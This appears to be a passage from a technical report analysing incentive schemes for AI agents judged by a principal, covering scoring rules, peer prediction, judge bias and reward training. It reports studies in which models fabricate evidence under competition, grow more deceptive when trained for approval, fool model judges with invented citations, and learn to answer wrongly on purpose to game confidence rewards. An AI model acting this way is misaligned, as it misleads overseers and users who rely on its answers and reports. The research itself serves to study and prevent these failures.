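Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case. Chen and colleagues explain this with a model in which each debater cares only about winning. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which the messages contain no information about the truth, so the incentive to win cannot guarantee any improvement. Improvement is still possible, and they cite other experiments in which competitive debate helped a judge. Their collaborative version also required debaters to check quotations and look for flaws in their own claims, so the change of goal may not explain the whole difference.

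*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) mainly changed the prompt, telling four leading models of that year that only one could win and the losers would be removed from the platform. Accuracy on difficult search questions fell from 24% in an ordinary debate to 20%. A score for factual accuracy also fell, from 0.50 to 0.26 on persuasive essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 on open research questions. The agents exaggerated more and attacked one another more often. Adding a judge who gave feedback on the proposals' quality reduced this behavior and raised the factual scores, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%.

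These results apply most directly to schemes that describe a contest to the models in a prompt. ALIGN's agents finish writing their candidates before the contest starts, so the contest cannot pressure them into inventing evidence, nor can it encourage them to check their work or find a better solution.

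## What happens when the principal judges wrongly?

Many tasks are impractical to audit, so the principal has to base rewards on its own verdicts. Those verdicts can be wrong by chance, or because the principal prefers some kinds of answer to others. In both cases, the agents compete for rewards that depend partly on the principal's mistakes.

### Forecasting approval instead of correctness

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its answer is correct but thinks there is only a 40% chance that the principal will approve it, perhaps because the correct solution looks unusual. The principal rewards the agent with one minus its Brier score, using the principal's own verdict as the outcome. The agent's expected reward is 0.51 if it reports 90% confidence and 0.76 if it reports 40%, so it does best to report 40%.

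The scoring rule is still working as designed, because 0.4 is an honest forecast of the verdict. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) explains that a proper score rewards an honest forecast of whatever label settles the payment, whether or not that label is true.

The principal might try to convert forecasts of approval back into beliefs about correctness. If it approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an agent that believes its answer is correct with probability *q* would normally expect approval with probability 0.3 + 0.5*q*, so a report of 0.75 would imply a belief of 0.9. But these rates are averages, and the agent in the example knows that its answer will look worse than most correct answers. The principal would convert the agent's report of 0.4 into a belief of 0.2 and conclude that the answer was probably wrong.

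Scoring forecasts against the verdict also affects which answer an agent submits. If *a* is the chance of approval, an honest forecast earns 1 − *a*(1 − *a*) on average, so agents gain from submitting answers whose verdicts are easy to predict. An answer the principal is certain to approve earns 1, compared with 0.76 for the correct but unusual answer. An answer the principal is certain to reject would also earn 1, but any extra prize for selection would make the agent prefer the approved one.

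Larger payments don't stop agents from pandering to a biased principal. In an example adapted from Della Penna, an agent answers yes or no to a question and earns 1 if its answer matches the verdict. The true answer is equally likely to be yes or no, but the principal decides yes 60% of the time, whatever the evidence. Answering yes therefore earns 0.6 on average, and answering no earns 0.4. If the payment is ten times larger, the advantage of pandering rises from 0.2 to 2. Larger payments can outweigh an agent's outside interest in the decision, such as a drug maker's profit, because that interest stays the same size, but the incentive to match a biased verdict grows with the payment.

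### Selecting for quality and for error

The principal's mistakes matter even when no agent tries to please the principal. An answer is more likely to win if the principal has overrated it, so the winning answer is usually worse than the principal thinks.

To see by how much, suppose that the principal's assessment is the answer's quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of an answer's lead over the average assessment is then quality and half is error. With three agents, the winner's assessment is about 1.2 above average, so its expected quality is about 0.6 above average. With 100 agents, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. More generally, the share of the lead that reflects quality is

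σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²),

where σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. If errors vary twice as much as quality does, only a fifth of the lead is real.

With normal errors, adding agents still helps, although the winner's apparent advantage grows faster than its real one. Adding agents can stop helping if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 100 also receives an enormous error, as might happen if the principal occasionally gave full marks to nonsense. These errors vary so much in size that the largest one always decides the winner. The winner's expected quality is then only average, because the errors are unrelated to quality.

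The table gives the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above average.

| Number of agents | Perfect judge | Normal errors | Normal errors and rare enormous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

In the last column, adding agents helps at first and then hurts. With 1,000 agents, at least one answer almost always has an enormous error, so the principal's choice is about as good as a random one.

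Averaging repeated judgments of the same answers reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next. With three agents and normally distributed errors, averaging 20 independent readings would raise the winner's expected quality from 0.60 to 0.83, close to the 0.85 of a perfect judge. Such averaging may have helped ALIGN. But if the principal favors long answers every time, averaging does not reduce that bias.

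Agents can also learn to exploit a consistent bias. Suppose padding a solution lowers its quality by 0.3 but raises the principal's error by 0.5. The assessment then rises by 0.2, so every agent has a reason to pad. If all three do, the ranking stays the same and the winner's expected quality falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If padding lowered quality by 0.6 and still raised the assessment, it would cancel the whole benefit of choosing among three agents.

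### What model judges favor

How much agents could gain this way depends on the judge and the feature. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one with an appealing but irrelevant feature. For most of the features below, another model had rewritten the pairs to add the feature to the wrong answer and remove it from the correct one. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose correctly.

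| Attraction of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Confident wording rarely misled these judges, but invented citations reduced Gemma's accuracy to about the level of guessing. The study doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs without such features, so the judges may have made some of these mistakes anyway.

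Instructions that warned the judge about invented citations raised accuracy on those pairs to between 75% and 91%. Asking the judge to criticize its own verdict afterwards helped less. Of the 106 pairs Claude initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism corrected 28. When criticizing its verdict, the judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still described the verdict as unbiased.

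Smaller and older judges are easier to sway. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had compared, altered them to favor the worse answer, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, which was probably ALIGN's principal, reversed 36.2% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was longer, 42.2% when it had more attractive formatting and 23.3% when it sounded more assertive. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 11.2%, 22.1% and 5.9%.

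These percentages overstate the bias somewhat, because the alterations also corrected some wrong verdicts. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, the alterations made 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. For Qwen, the counts were 886 and 416, a net loss of about 10 points.

When models scored job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding harmless padding affected the weakest of its eight judges about four times as often as the strongest ones. But one of the strongest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A majority vote among several judges helped little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Text written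 specifically to fool a model judge can also win its approval.

A judge may also favor its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favor their own style even without the names. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges follow a detailed marking scheme and is stronger when a judge recognizes an answer as its own.

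Some apparent self-preference may be poor judgement on hard questions, since a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge the answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the difference as self-preference. ALIGN's main experiment largely avoids self-preference because its principal was probably a different model from its agents, but a company that used one model for both roles would not.

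### Training models to win approval

A biased judge does more damage when agents learn from its verdicts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to please a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

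For each training item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing an audience of 20 different people, chose between them. The simpler method trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

GPT-4o then compared the test messages with their source material to look for deception. The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is the share of direct comparisons in which the trained model beat its untrained version.

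| Task | Model | Win rate | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simpler training method also increased deception in five of the six cases. The exception was again Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more accurate.

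The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For sales, the increases in the table amount to only about four extra deceptive pitches per model. The clearest increase is in Qwen's deceptive social media posts, which rose from about 17 to 49.

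El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% relative to its starting level, but disinformation in elections didn't change. They also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

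The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't notice when one contradicted the source. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on other knowledge, might punish invented claims. A principal without an answer key is in a similar position to the simulated audience. However, each model's messages competed against each other, so the results are evidence about training for approval and do not show that rivalry between agents makes the problem worse. They also don't apply directly to ALIGN, which doesn't train its agents.

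Telling agents to be honest may not be enough to prevent fabrication. Yang and colleagues studied competing merchants and found that only a warning that described the penalty for lying substantially reduced it, and only in the more advanced models.

### Scoring the agents against each other

If the principal's verdicts are unreliable, the principal could instead reward agents according to how their reports relate to one another's, an approach called peer prediction. Chen and colleagues use it in Peer Elicitation Games, the scheme mentioned earlier in which several models (the discriminators) judge the answers of another (the generator). The discriminators' majority verdict guides the generator. In this report's terms, each discriminator is an agent and its verdict is its submission.

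Paying discriminators for simple agreement would not work, because they could all call every answer correct and agree perfectly. Chen and colleagues instead use a reward that is zero for an agent whose verdicts never vary. It splits a batch of answers into two halves and counts each combination of verdicts from a pair of agents. Suppose that agents A and B judge eight answers:

| Verdicts | First four answers | Last four answers |
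|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 2 | 1 |
| A says correct, B says incorrect | 0 | 1 |
| A says incorrect, B says correct | 0 | 0 |
| Both say incorrect | 2 | 2 |
| Determinant | 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 | 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2 |

The determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. A's payment for its comparison with B is the product of the two determinants, 4 × 2 = 8. A's total payment is the sum of these products across all the other agents. If A had called everything correct, two of the four counts in each half would have been zero, making both determinants zero.

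On average, the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the underlying probabilities. This makes it possible to work out what dishonesty costs. Let *s* be the probability that an agent reports "correct" when it judges an answer correct, and *t* the probability that it reports "correct" when it judges the answer incorrect. Its strategy multiplies its expected payment by

(*s* − *t*)².

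An honest agent has *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, so it keeps the full payment. An agent that reverses a random 20% of its verdicts has *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.2, and keeps only 36%. No strategy pays more than honesty, whatever the other agents report, because the factor doesn't depend on what they do. The result requires at least two agents and four answers. It also assumes that the answers in a batch are similar and that each agent uses the same strategy for all of them.

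Splitting the batch keeps payments from being negative on average, but individual payments can still be negative, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say. This happens when two agents mostly agree on one half of the batch and mostly disagree on the other, because the determinants then have opposite signs.

### Reversed labels and shared mistakes

An agent that reverses every verdict has *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, so (*s* − *t*)² is again 1 and it earns as much as an honest agent. In the example, A's determinants would change from 4 and 2 to −4 and −2, but their product would still be 8. If all the agents reversed their verdicts, they would earn full payment while the majority rejected every answer it believed to be correct.

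The reward measures how much one agent's reports reveal about another's, and reversing the labels doesn't change that. No rule of this kind can avoid the problem if the designer knows nothing in advance about how the agents' judgements are distributed. In practice, checking a few answers already known to be right or wrong would reveal a reversal. Chen and colleagues assume that agents start close to honest reporting and stay there. They also claim that the agents' strategies converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. But every agent reversing its labels is also an equilibrium, so honest reporting can be unique only within the region where the agents start.

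Shared mistakes are harder to detect. If every discriminator sincerely but mistakenly judges 15 correct and 12 wrong, honest reports earn the full payment and the generator receives a majority verdict that 15 is right. Chen and colleagues assume that the agents' errors are independent given the correct answer, and justify this by saying that the models process their inputs separately. But earlier comparisons of different companies' models showed that separate models can make the same mistakes.

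Agents could even earn more by reporting something other than correctness. Suppose half of the answers are correct and two discriminators each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. If both report honestly, the determinant of their joint probabilities is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both instead report "correct" for long answers and "incorrect" for short ones, and half of the answers are long, they agree perfectly and the determinant is 0.5² = 0.25. The payment depends on the square of the determinant, so they earn nearly eight times as much by reporting length. If length is unrelated to correctness, an agent could not profit by doing this alone, because its reports would be unrelated to its peers' honest verdicts. But once the others report length, it earns the most by doing the same. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each agent has only one piece of information,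 its own judgement of correctness.

### What the peer experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using a generator and three discriminators with about seven billion parameters each. The discriminators updated their verdicts ten times. The table shows the accuracy of their final majority vote, the best other method tested, and the best single discriminator before the game.

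| Questions | Best other method | Best discriminator before | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The improvement on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, is substantial. The claimed gain of over 10% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, is true only in relative terms, since the score rose by 9 percentage points. Even the best GPQA score here is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

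The theorem about honesty doesn't explain these gains, because a model that only reported its existing judgement honestly would not have improved. One discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57.2% to 86.2%, and all three discriminators finished within about one point of one another. They probably moved towards verdicts that their peers shared, which helped because those verdicts were usually right. When the peers shared a mistake, the same process could spread it. The experiments also didn't compare the determinant with a simple reward for agreement among the same three discriminators, so they don't show whether the determinant was necessary.

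### Learning how much to pay

Some peer schemes require the principal to know how the agents' judgements are related before it can set payments that encourage truthful reports. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) show how the principal could learn this from the reports. In their model, the agents label items such as images, and examining an item takes effort. They can report what they saw, lie, or guess without looking. The principal may never learn the true labels.

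Learning is risky because a badly designed payment rule encourages agents to lie, which corrupts the data the principal learns from. The mechanism therefore keeps a range of possible patterns of agreement and chooses payments that make honesty worthwhile under all of them. As reports accumulate, the range narrows and the principal can pay less. Han and colleagues prove that reports stay truthful with high probability. Total regret, measured against a mechanism designed with full knowledge of the agents, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

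There is also a proof that a principal can make the best possible decisions, whatever the problem, only if each agent examines the items and either reports honestly or relabels its observations consistently. This is a good reason to want honest reports, but it doesn't help the principal identify the true labeling, because the mechanism learns only how the agents' observations are related. If the agents share a mistake, it becomes part of the pattern of agreement that the principal learns to reward.

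The guarantee also assumes that each agent considers only its current payment and that the other agents are honest. An agent that planned ahead might distort its early reports to increase its later payments.

### Keeping agents away from their own answer key

Della Penna proposes separating the decision from the evaluation. An agent's report can influence what the principal does, but the evidence that determines the agent's payment must come from elsewhere. He calls this settlement factorization.

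One of his examples is a company that asks several AI providers for plans to move its software to a new system. A single model could read the proposals, choose one, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payments. A persuasive proposal might then influence both the choice and the later judgement of success. Under settlement factorization, the model could still use the proposals to choose a provider, but payment would depend on hidden tests, records of the work or other providers' assessments. Using a separate evaluator model is not enough if it also reads the provider's proposal or a summary the provider wrote.

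The principal can measure an agent's remaining influence on the evaluation by replacing its report with others and checking how much the evaluation changes. Della Penna defines leakage, ε, as the largest difference in probability between the evaluation used and a reference evaluation that the agent cannot influence. If the highest and lowest payments differ by *L*, honest advice is safe when its advantage under the reference evaluation exceeds the agent's outside interest in the decision plus 2*L*ε. The factor of 2 arises because the evaluation might underrate the honest report and overrate the dishonest one.

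Separation also helps when many agents contribute to one decision. Suppose the right decision depends on two yes-or-no facts, and a separate group of agents observes each fact with 70% accuracy. The principal takes a majority vote on each fact. If it pays everyone according to the joint decision and the true outcome, an agent's report affects its pay only when it changes its group's vote. The principal could instead pay each agent for matching the majority of the others in its group. The table shows how much more pay an agent expects from an honest report than from the opposite one, as a share of the payment range.

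| Agents observing each fact | Paid for the joint decision | Paid for matching the others |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | at most 10% | 32% |
| 51 | at most 0.14% | 40% |

In a large group, an agent rewarded for the joint decision has almost no reason to be careful, while one rewarded for matching the others has slightly more reason than before. But rewarding agents for matching again depends on the others being right more often than wrong. If most of them share a mistake, an agent that sees the truth loses reward by reporting it.

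Leakage also measures distance from the principal's chosen reference evaluation, not from the truth. If that reference were another model's verdict, the principal could prevent every agent from influencing its own evaluation and still reward them all for saying what that model rates highly.

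## Do language models respond to these incentives?

The theories discussed so far assume that an agent tends to give whichever answer or report earns it the most reward. Whether a language model does this depends on whether the reward acts through a procedure outside the model, a description in the prompt, or training.

### A procedure that responds on the model's behalf

In ALIGN, the model never sees the reward. An outside procedure written by Zhu and colleagues responds to it, so the response is certain. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the procedure move just as steadily towards the answers the principal liked least. The "incentive" therefore applies to the procedure, not the model. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' replays, where a program chose the reports.

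### Can a model act on its own confidence?

A payoff described in a prompt works only if the model can derive a rule from it and can judge its own confidence well enough to apply that rule. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An agent that believes its answer is correct with probability *q* expects to score *q* − 3(1 − *q*) by answering, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75.

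Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models can apply such a rule when the prompt states it. They told each model to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and decline to answer if its confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied. The models did use their confidence to apply the thresholds. When the prompt let them decline but gave no threshold, they behaved as if they had one of their own. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on whether they declined as the other factors tested, including the content of the question and how easily a search could find relevant material.

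A model's stated confidence also helped predict whether it would decline, even after the researchers controlled for its output probabilities. Stated confidence was nevertheless worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These results show that models can follow a rule about confidence, which is easier than working one out from a payoff. The prompts offered no reward, and the one that set no threshold told the models it was better to be safe than sorry. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

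### The right rule applied to the wrong number

A model that follows the rule perfectly will still answer too often if it is overconfident. Sun and colleagues found that all five models they tested were overconfident, and that the models stated similar levels of confidence despite large differences in accuracy.

They also found that the models and people made different kinds of errors. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, about the same as the better models. But people's overconfidence shrank as they became less sure, and those who put their chances at 50% were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, when stated confidence fell by 10 percentage points, accuracy fell by about 25. If they are right about 83% of the time when fully confident, they are right about 58% of the time when they report 90%.

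Suppose such a model faces the penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Its 90% confidence implies an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for answering, so it answers. If it is right only 58% of the time, its average score is 0.58 − 1.26 = −0.68. The model has responded correctly to the incentive, but declining would have been better for both it and the principal.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models cannot detect what is missing from their training data. A person might recognize a name as Roman and realize that she knows little about Rome, whereas a model evaluates its answer only against what it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. All the questions had yes-or-no answers. The models are also no longer recent, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

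A human principal may not correct for this overconfidence. In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Seeing the answer alone added 4.2 points to their overconfidence, and seeing the model's confidence as well added 7.6 points without significantly improving their accuracy.

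### A penalty for sellers who lie

Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on agents that had a reason to lie. Each merchant in their simulated marketplace saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Any listed feature that the product lacked counted as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, the four models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest.

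The operator of the marketplace could not check the claims, so it based its penalty on the share of customers who complained. Each merchant had a reputation *R* between 0 and 1, and a lower reputation meant fewer sales. After each round, the merchant's reputation recovered slightly and then fell by

*c*(1 + λ*R*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The operator ignored complaints up to a threshold τ of about 7.5%, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The factor λ, about 3.6, made the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. This was because buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but only 89% without the threshold.

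The penalty protected buyers in part by moving sales away from merchants with poor reputations. To test whether it also made merchants more honest, Yang and colleagues compared four groups. Some merchants received a generic note asking them to reflect. Others received a reminder to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have lowered them, with no mention of honesty. The reminder first appeared when a merchant's reputation fell and, in the version shown here, stayed in the prompt from then on.

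| Penalty | Note | Fall in fabrication rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | – | – |
| no | generic | −0.04 to 0.02 | no note |
| yes | generic | about 0 | generic note, no penalty |
| yes | reminder | 0.17 to 0.62 | generic note, no penalty |

The penalty alone changed almost nothing, although the merchants could see their ratings fall. A rational seller would have connected its lost sales with its own false claims, but the models apparently did not do so without the reminder.

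The merchants lied freely when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales, so Yang and colleagues conclude that they became honest out of self-interest. But merchants that faced no penalty never received the reminder, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reminder. Yang and colleagues also report that a reminder shown in every round made merchants honest whether or not lying carried a penalty. The models may therefore have been responding mainly to the reminder, with the penalty determining only when they received it. If so, the scheme worked partly like ALIGN, since much of the response to the penalty came from code outside the model.

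Explaining the incentive in the prompt was less effective than the reminder. When the prompt spelled out in every round how fabrication would lower reputation and sales, the merchants often gave this as a reason to correct themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 0.5. With the reminder, it fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

The models were no better at exploiting the rule. A merchant could have lied just enough to keep its complaints below the threshold, but the merchants that Yang and colleagues instructed to do this lied too much. Their fabrication rates ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, and their reputations collapsed. An analysis that assumes rational sellers can therefore overestimate both how well a penalty deters lying and how easily sellers can evade it.

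### Training and deliberately wrong answers

Training on a reward can affect a model even if the model doesn't understand the reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that a model has an incentive to behave in a certain way only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. In this sense, trained models can respond very strongly to incentives, including features of the reward that its designer overlooked.

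The Brier score can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports a confidence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.76. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0, it scores 1. Honest reports score highest when the model is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong. Certainty about a right answer may be impossible, but a model can nearly always find an answer it knows is wrong.

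*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The term also covers declining to answer, if the reward scores that the same as a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues' training reward, which is 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of the reported confidence, repairs the problem. At an honest report, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*), so the expected reward is

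*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*².

An honest attempt that the model believes has a 0.6 chance of being correct now has an expected reward of 0.36, and a deliberately wrong answer gets 0. A better answer always has a higher expected reward, so accuracy and honesty no longer conflict. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains with the same total reward but also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

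Tan and colleagues work out which other rewards have this property. Write *f*(*r*) for the reward for a correct answer reported with confidence *r*, and *g*(*r*) for the reward for a wrong one. There are three conditions:

- The expected reward is highest when the model reports its belief, as with any proper score.
- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
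- As the reported confidence approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition is enough to prevent hacking. If the model reports honestly, its expected reward rises with its belief *q* at a rate of *f*(*q*) − *g*(*q*), so it benefits from a better answer as long as *f* is above *g*. By the second condition, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of 0, so a designer only needs to check it there.

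The Brier score alone fails this check, because at a confidence of 0 it pays 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Adding 1 for correctness makes the two equal, which is just enough. But if the designer doubles the weight on the squared error, the expected reward becomes

*q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*) = *q*(2*q* − 1).

This is negative whenever *q* is below 0.5, so on harder questions the model scores higher by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0. A logarithmic score is even worse, because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 0, and no fixed bonus for correctness can offset that. Restricting reports to a range such as 1/203 to 202/203 solves this if the weight on the score is small enough.

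### What the training experiments found

Tan and colleagues trained small open models with these rewards. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5 3B answered correctly after training. The last two columns use questions about several passages of text, two of which the researchers had removed at random. The questions were harder when the model needed one of the missing passages.

| Reward | Hackable? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Passages, easy | Passages, hard |
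|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | no | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | no | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | yes | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | yes | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model almost completely stopped giving correct answers, even to the easy BigMath problems, 95% of which it solved when trained on correctness. Tan and colleagues show that a model trained on a hackable reward may end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would be reasonable only if the model could not have solved the problem.

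Doubling the weight on the squared error affected the questions about passages more selectively. Accuracy fell by about 16% in relative terms on the easy questions and by 54% on the hard ones. This fits the prediction that a model gains from a wrong answer only when its belief is below 0.5.

The mathematics results fit the theory less well. The same reward eliminated correct answers on DeepMath but made little difference on the hard BigMath problems, even though the model could solve less than a third of them. The theory identifies when a deliberately wrong answer would earn more reward, but not whether the model will learn to give one during training. Tan and colleagues leave that question to future work.

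A reward that can't be hacked doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Another reward in the study met all the conditions, but the model trained with it solved only 29.2% of the hard DeepMath problems, compared with 41.9% for training on correctness alone. The conditions describe the best possible behavior under a reward, and a real training run may not reach it.

The shape of the reward matters for the same reason. Some proper rewards penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the opposite. The trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less.

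### Does training do more than instructions?

Damani and colleagues prompted the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. They compared the effects of this prompt and the confidence reward by testing models trained with and without the reward, each with and without the analysis. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the type of question used in training.

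| Training reward | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Asking for the analysis helped a little, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the reward reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%.

The effect carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the gap averaged 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with a reward for correctness alone. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question. A principal that relied on such training would still need to check the agents' confidence on its own tasks.

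### APSM when agents choose their answers

The same problem affects APSM, whose honesty guarantee does not cover the choice of answer. The scheme rewards every audited answer with a Brier score, so an agent that can choose its answer may have an incentive to be wrong on purpose.

Suppose the score has a weight of 1, there is one place of value 1, and an agent with a belief of 0.6 faces a rival that reports 0.6. If the principal selects the agent, its expected credit of 0.6 and its pivot charge of 0.6 cancel, leaving its expected Brier score of 0.76. The agent also expects 0.76 if the principal selects the rival. But if the agent submits an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0, it incurs no charge and earns 1.

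An agent that is more confident than its rival may still prefer the wrong answer. If its belief is *q* and the rival reports a lower figure *m*, an honest attempt has an expected payoff of

(*q* − *m*) + 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*² − *m*.

This exceeds 1 only if *q*² is greater than *m*. Against a rival at 0.6, trying to be right is the agent's best option only if its belief is above about 0.77.

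But the agents would not all give up. If the rival submits a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0, the agent with a belief of 0.6 expects 1.36 from an honest attempt. If both agents have a belief of 0.6, then in one equilibrium one tries and the other doesn't. The principal then gets one genuine answer instead of two to choose between, and loses the benefit of having several agents.

Damani and colleagues' repair also works here. The principal can add a payment of 1 for every correct answer, selected or not, and scale it for the chance of an audit as before. For a fixed answer, this payment doesn't depend on the report, so honesty remains the best policy. The agent facing a rival at 0.6 now expects 0.76 + 0.6 = 1.36 from an honest attempt and still gets only 1 from a wrong answer. An agent's payoff now always rises with its confidence in its answer, so it does best to submit the answer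 it thinks most likely to be correct. The principal pays up to 1 more per agent on average for each question.

No one seems to have tested whether language models would exploit APSM this way. Prompted models might not notice the opportunity, since many of Zhou and colleagues' agents failed to make simpler gains when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. Training on the payments would be riskier, because it can produce such strategies even if the model never calculates the payoffs.

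### Adjusting the penalties during training

A designer who can't predict how models will respond could try several rewards and keep the ones that work. Agarwal and colleagues do this with two models. The solver writes a program or declines the task, and the auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. Each model's best behavior depends on the other's, although they don't compete for rank.

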